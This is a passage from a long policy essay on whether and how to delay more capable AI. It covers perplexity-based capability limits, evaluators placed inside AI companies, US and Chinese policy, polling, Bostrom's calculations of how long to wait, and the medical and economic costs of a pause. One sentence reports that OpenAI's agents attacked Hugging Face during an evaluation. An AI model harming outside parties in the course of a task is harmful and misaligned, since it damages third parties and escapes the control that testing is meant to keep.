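Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses of the score, all of which Pachocki acknowledges. Developers test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable, so small improvements near that minimum may bring larger gains in ability.

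The comparison problem can be partly solved by dividing a model's total surprise by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens, provided that everyone uses the same text and nobody has trained on it. Suppose one company's software divides a passage into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.80 per token, while a rival's divides it into 200 and scores 0.95. The rival's model predicted the passage better despite its worse score per token, because its total surprise is 190 (200 × 0.95), compared with 200 (250 × 0.80) for the first company's model.

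Leaving out later training is a more serious flaw. A company could stop pretraining just short of the agreed score and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, which turned o1 into a much stronger programmer. The company would then have a far more dangerous model without breaking its promise. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. It adds that Pachocki didn't propose an initial limit.

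Perplexity also can't be used to judge how capable a model is relative to people, which is what OpenAI's statement most requires. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people did worse at this than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed human level years ago, well before it could do most human jobs. A limit "relative to people" would therefore have to use the other tests that OpenAI mentions only in passing.

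### Evaluators inside the companies

A limit on any measure is of little use if companies check their own compliance. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, who would check whether a company kept its promises during and after training. Someone with access to the training logs could see when a run started, how many chips it used and how its perplexity fell. This information would have settled the argument about Anthropic's November date.

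Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is apt, but this kind of supervision can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators are in a weaker position, because they have no legal powers and work at AI companies by invitation.

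A requirement for written risk assessments is even easier to meet in form only. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He still supports the requirement, because a bad report at least lets readers see that a company isn't trying.

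Critics on the other side worry about the government. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow would also protect the companies that helped write them. This objection is reasonable against detailed licensing of small developers, but weaker against a rule that applies only to the few companies training frontier models.

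### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow down, and ABC News attributes his administration's support for fast development to fear of losing the American lead over China. The White House's main step has been a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

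Congress may want to do more about AI. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their Senate leader's office has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a Columbia professor, says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that Trump would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a binding American limit before 2029 would probably need many Republican votes. The boldest proposal is a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

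China's government regulates AI more tightly than the US government does, but its published policy aims to spread AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither the plan nor the proposal limits how capable AI can become, and Chinese companies have continued to publish strong models that anyone can download.

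The US and China do hold talks on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump's summit with Xi this September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These are small steps, but the nuclear agreement does limit AI's autonomy, and both sides accepted it because neither gained anything by refusing.

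Amodei ranks further agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He would also block sales of advanced chips to China, which makes cooperation more awkward. However, the United States signed missile treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting computer sales to the Soviet bloc.

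### What people tell pollsters

Americans mostly favour caution, though their answers depend on the wording. In a 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, which nearly everyone likes, and didn't mention China or a pause.

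The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that a combined 64% thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or never build it. The institute campaigns for a ban, but only 5% supported fast development without regulation, and no plausible change of wording would make that a majority.

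Respondents to both polls stated a preference without having to give anything up. A voter who wants AI to go slower may still object if a better assistant or a promised medical treatment arrives two years late. Public opinion was enough to hold back human cloning because hardly anyone wanted the product. For the same reason, it could support a limit on superintelligence more easily than a limit on the tools people use at work.

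### What stays the goal

Every recorded measure to hold back AI postpones something more specific than AGI. Anthropic's delay postpones the start of one training run, and OpenAI withheld a model it had already built. A waiting period slows the use of AI in AI research. Thresholds based on perplexity would come closer to what advocates of deferral want, because they would hold back a level of capability, but only until monitoring improved.

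Anthropic and OpenAI both still intend to continue developing AI. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting progress, and that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason no longer applies if everyone pauses together, and wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause in that case. Amodei's other two reasons suggest he wouldn't. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and has designed its limits to rise.

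Berg and his colleagues also meant to resume their experiments, and did so within a year, once they had agreed on precautions. The companies' plans follow that pattern. Casar and Sanders want something more like the Biological Weapons Convention, in which states give up the goal itself. So far neither government has moved in that direction.

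## What waiting would cost

If more capable AI could cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who might have lived. About 62 million people died in 2024, or 170,000 a day, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations figures. Waiting would also mean losing whatever economic growth AGI would have brought, and it could let less careful developers get ahead.

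### A year's delay in numbers

Suppose AGI would prevent nearly all deaths, about 60 million a year. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) puts the world's population at nearly 8.2 billion, so a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.7% of people now alive. Suppose also that launching AGI carries some chance of killing everyone. Each percentage point of that risk equals, on average, the loss of 1% of humanity. Waiting a year therefore saves lives only if the extra safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, for example, the work would have to bring it below about 9.3%.

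The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | A year's delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than |
|---|---|
| AGI ends nearly all deaths at once | 0.7 points |
| AGI prevents only half of them | 0.35 points |
| Narrower systems would prevent half of them anyway | 0.35 points |
| AGI cures diseases but doesn't stop ageing, so each person saved lives ten more years | about 0.2 points |
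| The cures reach people ten years after AGI, whenever AGI arrives | still about 0.7 points |
| Hospitals can't deliver the cures before 2040, with or without the delay | 0 |

The fourth row compares years of life instead of deaths. If the average person has 40 years left, someone who would have gained 10 years counts for a quarter as much as the average person (0.7 × 10/40).

If every cure takes ten years to reach patients, a year's delay to AGI still moves every cure back by a year. The common argument that little is lost by waiting because AGI's benefits would arrive slowly is therefore only half right. Delay causes little loss only when something other than AI determines when the benefits arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds a similar pattern in how a company returns computing power to customers after finishing its safety work. Returning it gradually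 increases the loss from delay, but a limit on how much customers can use by a given date can make that loss small.

Waiting is also only worthwhile if the risk falls during the delay. If nobody does useful safety work in that time, or if the useful work can't begin until the system exists, waiting leads to more deaths without reducing the risk.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

These sums leave out future generations. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses no more than 1% of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth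 a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion.

Anyone who counts future people equally should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Even on this view, delay carries risk, because a pandemic or a war could end humanity during the wait. A year that lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points but adds 0.1 points of risk from elsewhere leaves the total unchanged. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against each other and finds that accepting a few per cent of risk from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk.

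### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up that second point of view and considers only people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now beats never launching when

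(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AGI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose to wait forever, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

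| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at an intermediate pace. If research goes fast, the work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary, while if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

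Bostrom's formula can be rearranged into a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. On these assumptions, people should launch superintelligence once the chance that it will kill everyone has fallen to about 19%. The calculation treats a 19% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 19% of humanity, because it gives no weight to the generations that would never exist.

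The formula also uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Bostrom gets by dividing one by 40 years. The actual rate, which is what matters over a delay of a few years, is about 0.7%, because most people alive today are decades from death. With 0.7% in the formula, the threshold drops to about 6%, and someone who starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 12 years instead of eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime and die at a higher rate. Even so, this simplification is a large part of why the waits in Bostrom's table are so short.

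How long to wait also depends on a person's values. In the same eight-month case, a person who cares 3% less about each later year should wait 2.6 years. If she also expects life after AGI to be twice as good, she shouldn't wait at all. People differ even more in how likely they are to die while waiting. A year's delay carries a 0.07% chance of missing the cures for a healthy 20-year-old, and a 10% chance for someone who is that likely to die this year. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are comfortable.

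### Where to put the pause

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once developers have a system they could deploy, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after that, as the easy problems run out. In this version of his calculation, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then delaying its deployment for some months or a few years.

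This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to delay building AGI, and it resembles Amodei's argument that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. But Bostrom's models assume that all the danger from AGI comes at launch. A system can also do harm while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Bostrom's plan also depends on a company stopping when its system is worth the most.

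Others object on ethical grounds. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A reader of the paper points out that, by the reasoning used to justify such a risk, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

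Bostrom told his readers that he doesn't endorse this perspective as a complete view, but thinks it is one plausible part of ethics and worth studying separately. He notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. That is a fair defence of the exercise. He also writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, though readers may be less careful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that ends "so we should go for it".

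### How much of the medicine needs AGI

All these calculations assume that AGI would transform medicine. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Cancer death rates are already falling by about 2% a year, but at that pace a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. If Amodei is right, a long delay would mean a great deal of illness and many deaths that AI could have prevented.

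Amodei observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from a bacterial immune system. They had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise what it could do. Amodei infers that someone clever enough to make the connections could already make many more such discoveries, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast. He therefore wants AI to be a "virtual biologist" that chooses and directs experiments and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data.

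Spotting a use for an odd piece of bacterial biology takes broad knowledge, so this part of the benefit probably needs a general system, but that system may not have to be autonomous. One that only gave advice could have suggested gene editing to a biologist, who would then have tried it. The work also may not need models much more capable than those of late 2026, which already prove new theorems. As proof that AI can solve important biological problems, Amodei cites AlphaFold, which he acknowledges is a narrow tool.

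Deferring more capable systems would therefore do less harm than giving up AI in medicine, perhaps much less. Bostrom's work shows how much this could matter. Suppose narrower systems or ordinary research cut age-related decline by 90% five years from now. A 50-year wait for AGI would then lose about as many lives as a 9.5-year wait without that breakthrough (5 + 45 × 0.1). Such a breakthrough would do more than almost anything else to make a long deferral tolerable, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely it is.

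### The slowest step

A cure also has to reach patients. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. AGI may speed up early research, but nobody benefits until a company has tested the drug, won approval and learned to manufacture it at scale. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would save only the time discovery takes now. Frey adds that much practical knowledge is unwritten. For example, foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn from blueprints how the work was organised.

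Amodei accepts that experiments, poor data and regulation limit what intelligence can do, so he predicts a century of progress in a decade rather than a year. But he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

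This is a good reply for drugs that work dramatically within weeks, but a much weaker one for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. Amodei says researchers would need reliable early signs of ageing to test these drugs quickly. This is a problem for the case against delay, because Bostrom's 1,400 years come from stopping ageing rather than from curing one disease after another.

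### Cancer before 2029

Thayer's plan to reserve most of the frontier developers' computing power for outside users is meant to advance medicine. In his Townhall column, he urges companies to stop racing towards self-improving AI and "start curing disease". Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and he wants Trump to use the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science, to cure it before his term ends. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme.

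Thayer calls the goal "very doable", but Trump's term ends in January 2029, so scientists would have little more than two years. Amodei's forecast, which is far more optimistic than most, allows five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he thinks cancer will probably be the hardest disease to eliminate completely. Thayer admits that neither the war on cancer Richard Nixon declared in 1971 nor Joe Biden's "moonshot" achieved its aim. He thinks the difference now is that a lack of computing power may be holding biomedical research back. If Frey is right, patients would still have to wait for trials and factories.

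The sum is also modest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent more than twice as much on computing for its own research and internal use.

The more useful part of the proposal separates medical research from the race to build better models. Thayer would use existing general models to research disease instead of replacing them with specialised ones. Someone who fears general models would gain little from this, but someone who fears self-improvement could support it, since hospitals and laboratories would get more computing power while the next generation of models came more slowly. If existing models then produced cures, waiting for better ones would do less harm. If they produced hardly any despite plenty of computing power, that would suggest either that medicine needs more capable AI or that trials and factories are limiting progress.

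### Growth forgone

Economists disagree even more widely about growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weakest-link argument to the whole economy. Machines improve quickly, but people still have to do some tasks, and those tasks hold back the rest. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises their result as possibly explosive growth after a 75-year delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's estimate that output might be 4% higher by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come much earlier. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%.

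If AI adds 4% to output over 14 years, a year's delay costs about 0.3% of annual output. If AI raises annual growth to 13%, a year's delay at ordinary growth of 2% leaves output about 10% lower than it would have been. At 30% growth, output would be about 22% lower. Reasonable forecasts of the loss differ by a factor of more than 70, so no single figure would be useful.

Weak links in the chain of production may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that faster growth requires automating nearly every link, but an attacker has to break only one. A model that is superhuman at programming could help someone damage the financial system long before it made most people richer. If so, waiting would sacrifice less than growth forecasts suggest and protect people from more harm.

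### Rivals and stored-up computing power

A delay can also make AI development more dangerous. If careful companies stop, less scrupulous ones may catch up, or the work may move to secret programmes and uncooperative states. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could shift research towards weapons, and that pausing too early may make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. People also remain exposed to danger from existing models during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats a month's pause as worthwhile only if it removes more future danger than people face from existing models during that month.

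The risks and benefits of a pause depend heavily on its form. Bostrom is fairly favourable to a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But a lead of a few months allows only a short pause. A joint pause by the United States and China would remove the problem of rivals for as long as both complied. It would also be more likely to become a permanent ban, which Bostrom regards as a disaster and some advocates of deferral would welcome.

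Another worry is an "overhang", in which chips and better training methods accumulate during a pause and developers then use them all at once. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months. After a three-year pause, the first new model could be trained with the equivalent of about 180 times as much computation as the last one. Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain in three yearly steps of less than six times each, and could have studied the models in between.

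That is close to the worst case. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and methods would improve more slowly without large experiments to test them. Governments could also end the pause in stages, allowing each new model only a limited increase over the last. This would deal with most of the overhang, but inspectors would need to keep the same access to data centres for years after the pause.
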